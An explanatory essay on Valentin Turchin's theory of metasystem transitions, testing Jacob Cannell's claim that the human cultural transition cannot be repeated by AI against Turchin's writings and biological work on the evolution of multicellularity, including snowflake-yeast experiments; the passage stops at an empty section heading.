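# The metasystem transition: from single cells to human culture, and whether AI could repeat it

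## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In a metasystem transition, several separate systems come under a new mechanism that controls them together. Valentin Turchin introduced the term in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) as part of a general account of evolution, and he included many-celled life and human culture as examples. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used the idea in an argument of their own.

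Jacob Cannell gave the best-known version of the claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* in April 2023. He wrote that human intelligence came from a "one time meta-systems transition", in which language joined brains into families, tribes, nations and civilizations. On his account, the human brain is a standard primate brain, scaled up a little and trained for longer, and a human without culture is not much smarter than an ape. He wrote that the transition "only happens once", so AI will not repeat it.

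Cannell, an engineer, was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects machines to go from human ability to overwhelming superiority too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Most of the post is about the efficiency of brains and chips, and only one paragraph, near the end, covers the transition. That paragraph matters to the argument because humans pulled far ahead of other apes with similar brains, which looks like a precedent for AI pulling far ahead of humans. One reader complained in a comment that the post's arguments did not show why the two cases should differ. They would differ if the transition humans went through can happen only once.

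That leaves three questions. What is a metasystem transition? Is human culture one in the same sense as multicellular life? If so, does "once" follow?

### Turchin and his book

Turchin (1931–2010) earned his degree in theoretical physics at Moscow University and worked on neutrons and solids at Obninsk, a science centre near Moscow. In 1964 he moved to the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, where he turned to computer science and created Refal, a programming language that became widely used in the Soviet Union. His political troubles began in 1968, when he signed letters against the crackdown on dissidents and wrote "The Inertia of Fear", an essay that circulated in samizdat, the underground copying of unapproved texts. In 1973 he defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov against attacks in the Soviet press. His institute demoted him and, in July 1974, dismissed him. He chaired the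 Moscow chapter of Amnesty International. The police searched his apartment, and in 1977 the authorities expelled him and his family. According to the curriculum vitae in Principia Cybernetica Web's *About Valentin Turchin* (1993), he spent two years at the Courant Institute in New York and then taught computer science at City College until 1999.

Secondary sources date *The Phenomenon of Science* to 1970 or to 1977. Columbia University Press published the first edition, in English, in 1977, and 1970 is a plausible date for the manuscript. Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science, explained the delay in his foreword. A leading Soviet publishing house had accepted the manuscript and stopped it only after Turchin came under attack on other grounds. Cliff Joslyn, Turchin's collaborator, gave 1970 as the date of writing in *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin*, a January 1990 note on Principia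 Cybernetica Web. Turchin's own preface is undated. Graham placed the writing before Turchin's "personal difficulties", which is hard to reconcile with 1970 if the difficulties began in 1968, though he may have meant the jobs Turchin lost in 1973 and 1974. The first chapter cites a seminar report from 1967, so Turchin was still working on the text in that year or later.

### Feedback and control

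Turchin wrote as a cybernetician. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. It starts from the simple idea that a system consists of subsystems, each of which is in some state at any given moment. *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, the book's first chapter, describes feedback as influence that runs in a circle. The state of subsystem A affects the state of subsystem B a moment later, and B then affects A. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the air temperature trips a switch, the switch turns the heating on or off, and the heating changes the air temperature.

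Turchin uses "control" to mean organization over time that serves a purpose. In *The Cybernetic Manifesto, Part I*, Turchin and Joslyn (1990) later wrote that an agency controls a system when the actions it chooses constrain what the system is free to do. The two definitions agree about the thermostat only if flipping a switch counts as choosing an action.

Turchin also gave influence a measure. Suppose B could be in any of N states with equal probability, and A settles which one. A has then passed B a quantity of information

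I = log N

With logarithms to base 2, fixing a dial in one of eight positions takes three bits. Two independent subsystems with N₁ and N₂ possible states have N₁N₂ joint states. Since log(N₁N₂) = log N₁ + log N₂, fixing the state of both takes the sum of what each would take alone.

All of this requires that we can say what steers what, and through which signals, though the controller need not be a person or even a single object. In an animal we can point to nerves and hormones, but it is much less obvious what to point to in a culture.

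### Selection at more than one level

Natural selection requires units that vary in ways that their offspring inherit and that affect how many offspring they leave. Organisms meet these conditions, as do the cells inside them, and groups of organisms may too. Turchin allows for selection at more than one level in a remark on what he calls the basic law of evolution. He writes that varying copies may compete as individual living beings, or they may be parts of a more complex form, such as a multicellular organism, in which case selection also acts on the structure of that larger form.

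A football league shows how competition at two levels can conflict. Players compete for attention and contracts, while clubs compete for the title. A striker who never passes may outscore his team-mates, but a club full of such strikers will lose to a club whose players pass. Which type of player becomes common depends on which competition matters more and on whether a manager can bench the selfish ones. The manager's power to bench players is a form of control, which connects the subject of levels to Turchin's work on control.

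The comparison fails in one respect, because winning clubs do not produce daughter clubs that inherit their style of play. Selection among groups, in the full biological sense, requires groups that reproduce and whose offspring resemble them. How far human societies do either is an open question.

### Cumulative culture

Culture here means what individuals learn from one another rather than inherit in their genes or work out alone. It becomes cumulative when it builds up over generations beyond anything one individual could invent. A bread recipe is a few lines long, for example, but it depends on domesticated wheat, milling, leavening and ovens, which took many people a very long time to develop. A clever person starting from wild grass would not get to a loaf in one lifetime. In the closing chapter of his book, Turchin similarly claims that scientific models could not exist in individual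 minds outside civilization and culture.

Cannell wrote that the brains of other animals learn for a lifetime and then die without passing on what they learned. Taken literally, this is too strong, since many young songbirds learn their songs from adults. His argument needs only the weaker claim that animal traditions don't accumulate as human ones do.

Whether something accumulates depends heavily on how well it survives copying. A calculation in Turchin's first chapter illustrates this, although he was explaining why nervous systems and computers rely on discrete states, not discussing culture. A message travels along 100 kilometres of wire, with a relay station at every kilometre. The signal can be at most 1 volt, and each kilometre of wire adds about 0.1 volt of noise.

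Suppose first that the message is the exact voltage. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of stretches. After 100 stretches it is 0.1 × √100 = 1 volt, as large as the strongest signal. A receiver who needs the value to within 0.1 volt will get it wrong about 90 percent of the time.

If each station recognizes only two states, it can restore each incoming signal to exactly zero or one volt before sending it on. Turchin puts the chance of an error on one stretch at about one in four million. Conveying the same value takes four yes/no signals, and the chance that any of them goes wrong over the whole line is about 0.01 percent.

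The wire is a rough model of tradition if each relay station stands for a generation. A technique that each learner imitates approximately will drift. A technique passed on in a form that learners can check and repair, such as a spoken formula or a written quantity, may last for centuries. Unlike relay stations, people also improve what they receive, which is an important difference that the model leaves out.

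### Fast takeoff

Fast takeoff, or "foom", is a rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks. Cannell defines it more narrowly, as a rise from the capability of a single human to that of human civilization within days or hours.

Proponents of a takeoff think it would be driven by another feedback loop. Unlike a thermostat, which counteracts a change, this loop would make each change enlarge the next, as an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. The same kind of loop forms when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker. A faint noise is amplified again and again, and within a second or so it becomes a howl, which stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum output. Much of the disagreement about takeoff concerns where the equivalent maximum lies for AI and how long one trip around the loop would take. Cannell thinks the valid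 technical arguments on both sides mostly come down to efficiency.

Cannell calls fast takeoff possible but unlikely, and he expects AI to bring "enormous transformation" even without it. In the discussion under his post, two readers agreed that the likely course was slower, with people and AI systems working together to achieve a roughly hundredfold improvement over six to twelve months, give or take a factor of ten. That would be alarming, but it would not show that Cannell was wrong to call a faster takeoff unlikely.

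### A new individual or a new inheritance

The word "transition" covers two different kinds of event. Units that used to live and reproduce separately can merge into a new individual, or a new channel of inheritance can open, so that later generations can inherit something they could not inherit before.

A merger of parts into a new individual and a new channel of inheritance can each occur without the other. When single cells joined to form the first animals, a new individual appeared, but it still passed on DNA as its single-celled ancestors had. When an apprentice learns barrel-making from an unrelated cooper, knowledge reaches the next generation through teaching rather than genes, but the two remain separate people with separate families. The test for a merger is whether the parts can still reproduce on their own, and the test for a channel of inheritance is whether variants are copied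 along it faithfully enough to build on.

Cannell's paragraph moves between merging and inheritance within a few lines. He is describing merging when he writes of brains "networking together" and organizing into tribes and nations. His remark about animals that die without transmission concerns inheritance. His reason for saying "once" also more or less concerns inheritance, since it is that there are no levels of universality above the one humans have reached. Universality is the ability to carry out any computation or learn any skill given enough time and memory, and the members of a society can have it without the society becoming a single organism.

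Turchin had already mixed the two ideas. In his closing chapter he calls humanity a "super-being" with science as its "super-brain", and he takes the joining of cells into an organism as a reason to hope that people can integrate without losing their freedom. Yet an example in the same chapter separates the two ideas. Turchin writes that ant society is absolutely stable, and he suspects that ants have entered an evolutionary blind alley because uniting them "does not bring brains into contact". An ant colony is about as thorough a merger as animals have achieved, with most workers leaving reproduction to a queen. If that still counts as a blind alley, then communication between brains was what mattered to Turchin in the human case, at least in this passage.

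The definition does not settle which of the two is meant. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory*, Joslyn, Turchin and their colleague Francis Heylighen describe the metasystem transition as the process by which control emerges in evolutionary systems. A body fits that description, and on a generous reading so does a scientific community, even though its members never merge.

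The history of how cells gave up independent reproduction can show whether mergers recur and what they require, but not whether machines could gain a channel of inheritance beyond language. If human culture proves to be a new channel without a new individual, multicellular life is a weak precedent for it, and Cannell's "once" has to rest on his argument about universality.

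## Turchin's concept of the metasystem transition

A metasystem transition is, in short, "the process by which control emerges." Turchin and Joslyn give a longer definition in Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition*. It starts with a system S of any kind and some way to make copies of it, possibly with variations. A new system, S′, unites these copies and adds a mechanism that controls "the behavior and production" of the S-type subsystems. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S, and its creation is a metasystem transition.

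On a strict reading, Turchin's definition requires control over the production of the parts as well as their behavior. A body meets this requirement because it controls what its cells do and how many of each kind it makes. An orchestra does not, because the conductor controls how violinists play but doesn't make violinists.

Turchin and Joslyn call the original system S the scope of a metasystem transition and the number of integrated systems its scale. They set the minimum scale at one, so a transition can occur without copying S. They count a transition with a single subsystem because a new level of control still appears.

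In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin describes the transition in two ways. Structurally, a control subsystem X joins with many similar subsystems A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Functionally, the highest activity of the old system comes under the control of a new activity. Turchin and Joslyn later wrote this second version as a formula:

control of A = A′

The formula lets an observer identify a transition without knowing the system's internal structure. This was useful at the time because, as Turchin admitted, researchers knew "virtually nothing" about how the brains of higher animals are organized. But the two descriptions don't always identify the same events, and this mismatch causes much of the trouble with the concept.

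### From movement to culture

Turchin used the formula to lay out a sequence of six steps, from the first organs of motion to human society.

1. Control of position = movement. In the simplest cells, chance decides where the parts lie. Cilia, flagella and a mobile membrane set them in motion. An amoeba benefits even from moving at random, because it reaches food in more places.
2. Control of movement = irritability, or the simple reflex. Movement now depends on the surroundings. The hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, squeezes itself into a ball when someone pricks it, because its sensing cells connect directly to the cells that work its muscles.
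3. Control of irritability = the complex reflex. A network now stands between sensing and acting, and the response also depends on an internal goal. A frog's eye and brain pick out small moving objects, and the frog leaps at them. It can starve among insects that keep still.
4. Control of reflexes = associating. Experience can now change the connections. A dog that hears a whistle at every feeding comes to salivate at the whistle alone.
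5. Control of associating = thinking. A human being can connect things that experience has never put together.
6. Control of thinking = culture. A shared language and shared norms guide how the members of a society think.

Turchin (1991) later called the third step the "stage of ant", meaning that the animal is born with elaborate programmes that experience doesn't alter. Real ants do learn things, for instance routes, so the label is better taken as naming a kind of control than as describing ants.

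Turchin explains the fifth step with the example of a dog, a bench and a fence. The dog knows that the bench can move, and if someone puts it beside the fence, the dog jumps onto the bench and then over the fence. But an untrained dog never drags the bench there itself, because it cannot picture the bench beside the fence as a goal.

Turchin also gives a schematic example. Suppose an animal knows that situation A leads to B, C or D, that D leads to G, H, I or J, and that I leads to B, C or Z. It is in A and wants Z. Nothing it has learned leads straight from A to Z, so it does nothing or flounders. A person tries out chains in imagination, gives up on A → B → E, and eventually finds A → D → I → Z. The person produces this new chain by working on the original list of links, which is all the environment supplied. Apes can do this to some extent, since they stack cubes to reach a hanging lure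 and split a stick that is too thick for a pipe, but Turchin still draws the line between apes and humans.

Thinking then made culture possible, because a being that can connect anything with anything can give things names. Turchin's example is a scout who watches enemies enter and leave a cave. He bends a finger for each man who goes in and straightens one for each who comes out, so the fingers still bent give the number of men inside. With larger numbers, the brain alone would lose count. In Turchin's view, language lets people build models outside their heads that they can share, improve and hand on.

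Turchin describes two transitions where Cannell describes one. Turchin's first transition took place inside the brain, and the second, which depended on it, joined people into societies. Cannell's claim that the human brain is a scaled-up standard primate brain is hard to reconcile with the first transition.

The list also has no formula for many-celled life, although Turchin and Joslyn call it "the classic example" of a metasystem transition. Turchin explains in the book that the joining of cells changes only structure and "is not describable in functional terms". Single cells already respond to stimuli, and many-celled animals merely do it better.

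Culture is the only step on the list whose parts are whole organisms, and in that respect Turchin compares it with the origin of many-celled life. But he says its significance is immeasurably greater and that the only fair comparison is with the emergence of life itself. His reason is that people can now generate and discard variants in their heads, much faster than through births and deaths. This argument is about a new way of evolving and doesn't depend on people having merged as cells did. So even on Turchin's own account, multicellularity is a poor guide to what was special about culture.

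### Why the lower level multiplies

Turchin argues that a controller begins to form while the parts are still few, and that the parts multiply only after that. He calls this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, meaning the level just below the new controller.

His reason is partly arithmetical. Turchin imagines an animal with n sensors and n muscle-driving cells, each of them either on or off. If each sensor connects to one driving cell, and the connection either copies the signal or reverses it, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of behaviour. If the state of every driving cell may depend in any way on the states of all the sensors, the number becomes

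(2ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) = 2^(n·2ⁿ)

For n = 100 that number has more than 10³¹ digits. Trial and error cannot search a space of this size, but it can search combinations of a few elements. When a combination works, evolution can copy the whole of it and use it as a single element in the next search. This explains why complex organisms have hierarchies and why a controller has to start small.

Heylighen, Turchin and Joslyn add a feedback loop in Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level*. A controller makes it worthwhile to have more parts and more varied ones, and having more parts in turn makes a better controller worthwhile. Change speeds up for a while and then slows as the system reaches a new equilibrium. For example, a grocer with a good system for running two shops can easily open a third, and a chain of two hundred shops will justify a much better system.

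The biological example is the genetic code. Once sequences of four kinds of nucleotide could specify proteins, the molecules grew to many thousands of nucleotides. For humans, Turchin points to the cerebral cortex, which he took to be the store of associations. If thinking controls associations, that store should have expanded once thinking began.

### The stairway effect

Turchin thought that some transitions open the way to a whole series of others. He compared this to a small child at the foot of a giant stone staircase. For years the first step is too high, but once the child can climb it, the child can climb the rest, since every step is the same height.

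In material culture, a metasystem transition happens when a person makes a new tool. A person uses tool B to work on objects of kind A, then makes tool C to make better Bs, and tool D to make better Cs. Each tool becomes an object that the next one is used to work on. For these transitions to continue, each must happen inside a larger system that survives it, which Turchin calls an ultrametasystem. Here that system is human production as a whole, driven by people.

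Turchin finds a series of transitions on this staircase. People joined a stone point and a wooden shaft into one tool. Farmers and herders began to control the plants and animals that their ancestors had only found. Smelters began to make the material for tools, while earlier craftsmen had used what they found in nature. Engines began to drive the moving parts of machines, and then automatic devices began to control the engines. Some of his dates are wrong by a wide margin (he put the start of farming about 7,000 years ago, several thousand years too late), but his argument depends only on the order of the transitions.

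Turchin describes similar transitions in ideas. At first, he writes, people, like animals, took whatever satisfied them as good. Then society's standards came to control what counted as satisfaction, so that a hunter's pride in his endurance could outweigh his discomfort. A further transition came with critical thinking, when people noticed that they could examine and change those standards, and this led to science. Language went through its own transitions, and logic and mathematics also fit the pattern. A proof operates on statements as addition operates on numbers, and modern mathematicians study whole axiomatic theories as objects.

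Turchin expected science to undergo the next metasystem transition. The number of scientific articles was doubling every 12 to 15 years, and researchers had to choose between reading and working. He cites a Soviet study of science which found that examiners rejected 40 percent of applications concerning coal-mining combines as repetitive in 1946, and 85 percent in 1961. He thought science had outgrown its habits of organization and needed a scientific way of controlling itself.

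Turchin's theory therefore implies that transitions recur, including within human culture. Anyone who borrows his term to say that the human transition "only happens once" has to explain why it differs in kind from the later ones. Turchin's definition doesn't include such a reason, and the stairway effect suggests that the first step is the hard one.

### What he expected of humanity

The book's closing chapter extends the sequence into the future. Turchin expected scientists to formalize the language of science completely, so that machines could take over routine work and eventually formulate experiments themselves. He had no doubt that people would later be able to exchange information directly between their nervous systems. A higher system of control would then have to arise over the joined network. He thought individual consciousness might survive unchanged, with something alien above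 it, or separate minds might merge into "a single Supreme Soul". He considered the merger more probable and more attractive, partly because the merged consciousness would be immortal in principle.

Turchin worried that humanity might settle into the perfectly stable happiness of Zamyatin's and Huxley's novels, and he wanted guarantees that no structure of control would ever be the final one. He also conceded that humans might be unsuitable for further integration. He thought our species might be in a labyrinth, so he advised preserving as many variations as possible and remembering where the other corridors were.

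Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, dated October 1989, differs in tone from the book, which came out twelve years earlier. In it, Turchin and Joslyn forecast integration in two dimensions. In width, cultures would grow together into a world society with a world government. In depth, some people would connect their nervous systems and become immortal "human super-beings". Because joining had to be voluntary, they expected only a small part of humanity to do it. This part would come to control the universe, while everyone else would carry on as "human plankton", unable to compete.

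None of this follows from the definition. We can't infer from a sequence of past transitions which one comes next or whether the parts will consent to it. The manifesto is also hard to reconcile with the book's best advice. A small group that controls everything and that nobody can compete with is very close to the final controller that Turchin had wanted guarantees against.

### Four hard cases

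Adding even a cheap timer to a thermostat counts as a metasystem transition under Turchin's formula. Turchin describes a living equivalent of an ordinary thermostat, an imaginary sea animal that prefers water at 16°C. One nerve cell fires at a rate that depends on the actual temperature, another keeps firing at the rate that corresponds to 16°C, and the difference makes the animal rise or sink. An ordinary thermostat's highest activity is regulation. A timer that lowers the setting at ten every evening controls that regulation, so it fits the formula. It doesn't matter that there is only one thermostat, because the minimum scale is one.

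It is harder to decide whether a market counts as a metasystem. Bakers who charge too much lose customers and close, and high profits bring in new bakers, so prices affect both the behaviour and the number of the parts, which seems to fit "behavior and production". But nobody sets the general price of bread, and the definition in the book requires a control subsystem X. The manifesto is stricter still, since it requires a will that chooses its actions. Principia Cybernetica, however, allows that control in the earliest many-celled organisms consisted only of holding the cells together, with no separate organ to do it. By that standard, a market should count too.

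Heylighen's restatement of Turchin's concept fits the market better. In *(Meta)systems as Constraints on Variation* (1995), he defined a system as a constraint on variety, meaning that only some of the possible combinations of its parts' states occur. In a metasystem, the constraint itself can vary, and a further constraint limits how it varies. For example, an animal with a fixed reflex responds to a stimulus in only one of the many possible ways. In an animal that learns, the link between stimulus and response can change, but experience limits how it changes. Heylighen kept the word "control" for cases in which a separate system imposes the constraint, so a market has constraint without control, which seems right.

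Turchin says that an anthill may fairly count as a single organism and that it is "of course" a metasystem in relation to the ant. The colony is therefore a transition in structure, but its top level has no new function because the ants create no new models of reality. This is why Turchin could still call the colony a blind alley.

The last case comes from Turchin's own profession, computing, where Principia Cybernetica counts two early transitions. The first was John von Neumann's design for a computer, in which a stored program controls the four arithmetic operations that a mechanical calculator performs. The second was Fortran, which added a third level, a program that translates what the user writes into the program that the machine runs.

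Turchin's main work in computer science, supercompilation, took this further. A supercompiler traces the ways another program could run when some of its inputs are unknown, then writes a new program that does the same job with less work. Given a program that raises x to the power n, and the value n = 3, it can write one that computes x·x·x. It literally controls the production of programs, although the finished program runs without it. A supercompiler is also a program, so it can work on a copy of itself. This is the clearest example of a transition that people can repeat at will, and it meets the definition about as well as anything in biology does.

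### Objections to the concept

An obvious complaint is that the term covers too much. Principia Cybernetica Web proposes to reconstruct all of history since the Big Bang as a sequence of metasystem transitions. Turchin assumes that any qualitative change comes from a metasystem transition at some level of a system. If every important change is a metasystem transition by assumption, we learn very little from calling culture one.

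Turchin's best reply is that transitions differ in size and place. One deep inside a system, "in the provinces" as he puts it, may hardly affect the whole, whereas one at the highest level of control changes all of it. Fixing a point to a shaft and learning from experience are both metasystem transitions, but their consequences differ enormously. This is a reasonable way to sort cases, but it implies that a transition's size and place matter far more than the fact that it is a metasystem transition. That greatly weakens any argument that two changes will behave alike because both are metasystem transitions.

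"Control" also changes meaning along the sequence. In the first step it means setting something in motion, and Turchin himself says that the resulting movement is uncontrolled and unrelated to the environment. In the second step, controlling movement means making it depend on the environment. In the fifth step, controlling associations means nearly the opposite, freeing them from the environment.

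In Heylighen's version, the steps do have something in common, since each adds or constrains variation. Movement introduces variation in position, and irritability constrains it. Learning lets reflexes vary within the limits of experience. Thinking lets associations vary much more widely, and culture limits what people do with that freedom. This makes the concept more consistent but less specific, because a constraint needn't serve any purpose, whereas Turchin had begun by defining control as purposeful organization in time.

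Turchin relies on copying, random variation and the survival of useful combinations, so a biologist's first objection, which would probably be that the theory has no mechanism of selection, isn't quite fair. His arithmetic about nerve nets is also a real argument for why evolution builds in layers. The mechanism works well for the steps that take place inside one animal, because nerve cells in the same body share their genes and have no future apart from it, so whatever helps the animal helps them all.

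Turchin's concept works much less well when independent organisms join. A cell or a person may do better by taking the benefits of the group and contributing nothing, and Turchin doesn't explain what stops them. Biologists have proposed mechanisms that could stop cells from doing this. Turchin's defenders can borrow them, but then the explanation comes from the borrowed theory rather than from his. In their Principia Cybernetica manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn also write that a transition must always come from outside causes, "from 'above'", yet in the next item they place the major transitions within natural selection by trial and error. Perhaps "above" only means the environment that does the selecting, but they don't say so.

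Turchin may have chosen his steps by looking back from humans. His list runs straight from the amoeba to the scientist, dropping plants early and leaving out sexual reproduction. The list also differs between sources. The book begins with movement as the control of position, whereas Principia Cybernetica's *Irritability* begins with the hydra, compares it with primitive plants, and gives the first formula as "cell-irritation = control of actions". The manifesto includes self-copying molecules and many-celled organisms among its examples, but the book's sequence has no formula for either.

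The law of branching growth is the best defence, because it makes a prediction. The level below a new controller should expand after the controller appears if the step is real, but not if it is invented. Turchin weakens this test by saying that, in a functional description, the transition becomes visible only after the lower level has branched out. Anyone who dates the controller by that growth will always find the two together.

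The law is hard to test in the human case. Turchin lists skull capacities of 600 to 685 cubic centimetres for gorillas, 800 to 900 for Pithecanthropus (now *Homo erectus*), 1,100 to 1,600 for Neanderthals and 1,200 to 1,700 for modern humans. The growth is clear, but skull volume doesn't show when the control of associations began. Testing the law would require separate evidence of when the new controller appeared, such as the anatomy of a nerve centre or the first tools that nobody could have made without planning.

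## How single cells became multicellular organisms

The transition to multicellular life starts with cells that can live alone and ends with cells that can reproduce only as parts of a larger body. Turchin did not explain what stops some cells from living off the others along the way. Biologists have worked on that problem for decades, and they can now watch the early stages of the transition in test tubes.

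*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) divides a transition into the formation, maintenance and transformation of a social group. Cells form a group either because daughter cells fail to separate after division or because separate cells clump together. The cells then cooperate, for instance by making a glue that holds them together. Making glue takes energy, so a mutant that makes none can divide faster while its neighbours' glue holds it in place. A group lasts only if something limits such cheats. In larger groups, some cells specialize in feeding or protecting the rest, while others become eggs or spores. By the end, cells can have lasting descendants only through the body's reproduction. A mouse's skin cell, for example, divides many times, but its descendants die with the mouse.

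### Which events count

The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up the standard list of "major transitions" in 1995. As *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) explains, the two biologists defined these mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. They added that units that could replicate independently before a transition can replicate only as parts of a larger unit after it. Their list runs from replicating molecules in compartments through chromosomes, DNA and protein, eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus, like ours), sex, multicellular life and colonies to human societies (*Early evolution without a tree of life*).

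The last entry meets only one of the two criteria, because language gave human societies a new channel of inheritance without a merger. Many biologists now use only the replication criterion and call an event that meets it an evolutionary transition in individuality. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* lists four uncontroversial cases: the first protocell, the eukaryotic cell, multicellularity and eusociality. In eusocial species, such as ants and termites, most members of a colony raise young that are not their own. The replication criterion is much stricter than Turchin's formula, which a thermostat with a timer satisfies.

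David Queller, another evolutionary biologist, divided the transitions by whether the partners are related. Fraternal transitions join relatives, such as the cells of an embryo or the sisters in an ant colony. These partners start out alike, so they gain from numbers and from dividing up the work. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners that have different abilities. The eukaryotic cell most likely began when a bacterium came to live inside a host from the archaea, another branch of microbial life. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Because kinship can't align the interests of unrelated partners, they need another common interest, and the most reliable one is that neither can reproduce without the other.

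Richard Michod, a theorist of these transitions, describes the change as a transfer of fitness from the cell to the group, where fitness is roughly the number of descendants a unit leaves. A small calculation shows how that can happen. A cell living alone must both survive and reproduce, so its fitness can be modeled as the product of its scores at the two tasks. Suppose a generalist scores 0.4 at each task, while a specialist scores 1 at one and 0 at the other. Alone, the generalist has a fitness of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and either kind of specialist has a fitness of 1 × 0 = 0.

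If two cells pool their work, we add their scores for each task before multiplying. Two generalists reach 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but two opposite specialists reach 1 × 1 = 1. Specialization raises the group's score but leaves each cell unable to produce descendants by itself. In *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Wilmsen and Kost (2026) write that fitness "has been exported to the higher-level unit". They also point out that many groups never reach this stage. For example, the cells of a bacterial film on a wet surface disperse and later settle in new combinations, so there is no line of parent and offspring films for selection to act on.

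### Why a cell would give up reproducing

Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, gives the condition under which natural selection favours helping others at a cost to one's own reproduction. For an individual that stays with its parent and helps to raise siblings, Bourke writes it as

b × r(sib) > c × r(off)

Here b is the number of extra siblings the helper makes possible, and c is the number of offspring it gives up. The two r terms are the helper's genetic relatedness to its siblings and to its offspring.

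Suppose a cell could either produce ten daughter cells or become a body cell whose work lets the group produce twelve extra cells. If the whole group descends from one founding cell, the cell's relatedness is 1 both to its own daughters and to the extra cells. Since 12 × 1 is more than 10 × 1, selection favours becoming a body cell. Now suppose the group is a clump of four unrelated strains in equal numbers. The cell's relatedness to the average member of the group is only ¼, and 12 × ¼ = 3, which is less than 10. Selection would favour helping only if it let the group produce more than forty extra cells.

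Mutation will eventually produce cheats even in a group founded by a single cell. Starting each new generation from a single cell again separates these cheats from the helpers they exploit. Suppose every cell leaves five descendants, plus up to four more in proportion to the share of helpers in its group, and that helping reduces a cell's own total by one. In a group that is half helpers and half cheats, a helper leaves 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 descendants and a cheat leaves 5 + 2 = 7. If groups reproduce by breaking into mixed lumps, cheats become more common every generation. If each new group grows from one cell, it contains only helpers or only cheats, apart from new mutations. A helper then leaves 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 descendants and a cheat leaves 5, so helpers become more common instead.

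Bourke concludes that conflict played no part in the origin of multicellularity, because the first groups were small clones with too few cell divisions for harmful mutations to matter much. But he adds that earlier transitions had already dealt with other conflicts. Cells could restrain stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, and genes that get into more than their fair share of eggs and sperm. Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent had limited the conflict between mitochondria and the nucleus. Mutant cells became a serious danger as bodies grew larger, and cancer occurs when the controls on them fail.

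Insect colonies have more internal conflict than clonal organisms because family members are not genetically identical. In an ordinary sexual family, an individual is related by one half to both a full sibling and its own child. Jacobus Boomsma, a biologist who studies social insects, considers this equality the necessary condition for eusociality and sees almost no role for conflict at its origin. Bourke thinks the equality is correct but may be incomplete, because it leaves out who replaces the founding queen. A daughter who takes over will raise her own offspring, related to her by one half, while a daughter who helps her sister take over will raise nieces and nephews, related to her by one quarter. In a clone, relatedness is 1 whichever cell reproduces.

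Bourke seems to have the stronger argument here, since colonies do need policing. In many ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into males, and other workers stop them from doing so. Boomsma's strongest argument is that transitions begin only in closed families with one lifelong founding pair, and never in open societies whose members can mate outside. This would exclude human societies.

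### Snowflake yeast

Brewer's yeast usually lives as single cells. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues started with ten genetically identical populations of it. Once a day, they let each tube stand for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom 100 microlitres to fresh medium. After the first week, they replaced the wait with ten seconds in a centrifuge. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so the procedure favoured any mutant that formed clusters.

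After 60 transfers, branching clusters shaped like snowflakes dominated all ten populations. They were 34 percent fitter than single cells when the experimenters selected for sinking. Without that selection they seemed to be about 10 percent less fit, although the evidence for this difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance.

Yeast can form clusters after a single mutation, the loss of a gene called ACE2, which leaves daughter cells attached to their mothers. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, this is a fortunate way to form a group because the cluster is a branching tree. When a branch breaks off, all its cells descend from the cell at the break, so a new cluster can start with many cells and still have a single recent founder. The paper calls this "a geometric consequence" of the body plan, and it requires no policing or controller.

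Ratcliff and colleagues then tested whether selection was acting on clusters rather than on cells. They divided one population into nine and gave the yeast 5, 15 or 25 minutes to settle. After 35 more transfers, the clusters given only 5 minutes sank about 20 percent faster than the others. They also grew to more than twice their ancestors' size before reproducing. Size at reproduction is a trait of the whole cluster rather than of any one cell, so this is good evidence that selection had shifted from cells to clusters.

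Their evidence for a division of labour is more modest, because the only specialists were cells that died. Dead cells are weak links where branches can break off, so a large cluster can produce more and smaller offspring. Between the 14th and the 60th transfer, offspring in one population shrank from 40 percent of their parents' size to less than 20 percent, while cell death became more common. When the experimenters chemically induced cell death in the earlier yeast, its offspring also became proportionally smaller, so cell death is a likely cause of the change.

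In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) continued the work for 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. They deleted ACE2 at the start, so their experiment tests what happens to groups after they form. Of the fifteen populations, five could not use oxygen, five depended on it and five could live with or without it.

All five populations that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. The average cluster radius rose from 16 to 434 micrometres, a roughly 20,000-fold increase in volume, and the number of cells per cluster rose from about 100 to about 450,000. The cells became longer, and their branches wound around one another, so a cluster could hold together after individual bonds broke. Clusters that had been weaker than gelatin became as tough as wood. The ten populations that could use oxygen remained microscopic,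 probably because cells inside a large cluster get too little oxygen.

Larger clusters should have a similar problem getting food. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) reports that clusters above a certain size overcome it without any circulatory organ. Their metabolism changes the density of the liquid around them, which makes it flow and bring in nutrients fast enough for growth to remain exponential. Yet after thousands of generations the yeast had no tissues. The yeast experiments show that the first steps are easy and that clusters can then become large, but not how long complex bodies take to evolve.

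### Cheats, predators and other microbes

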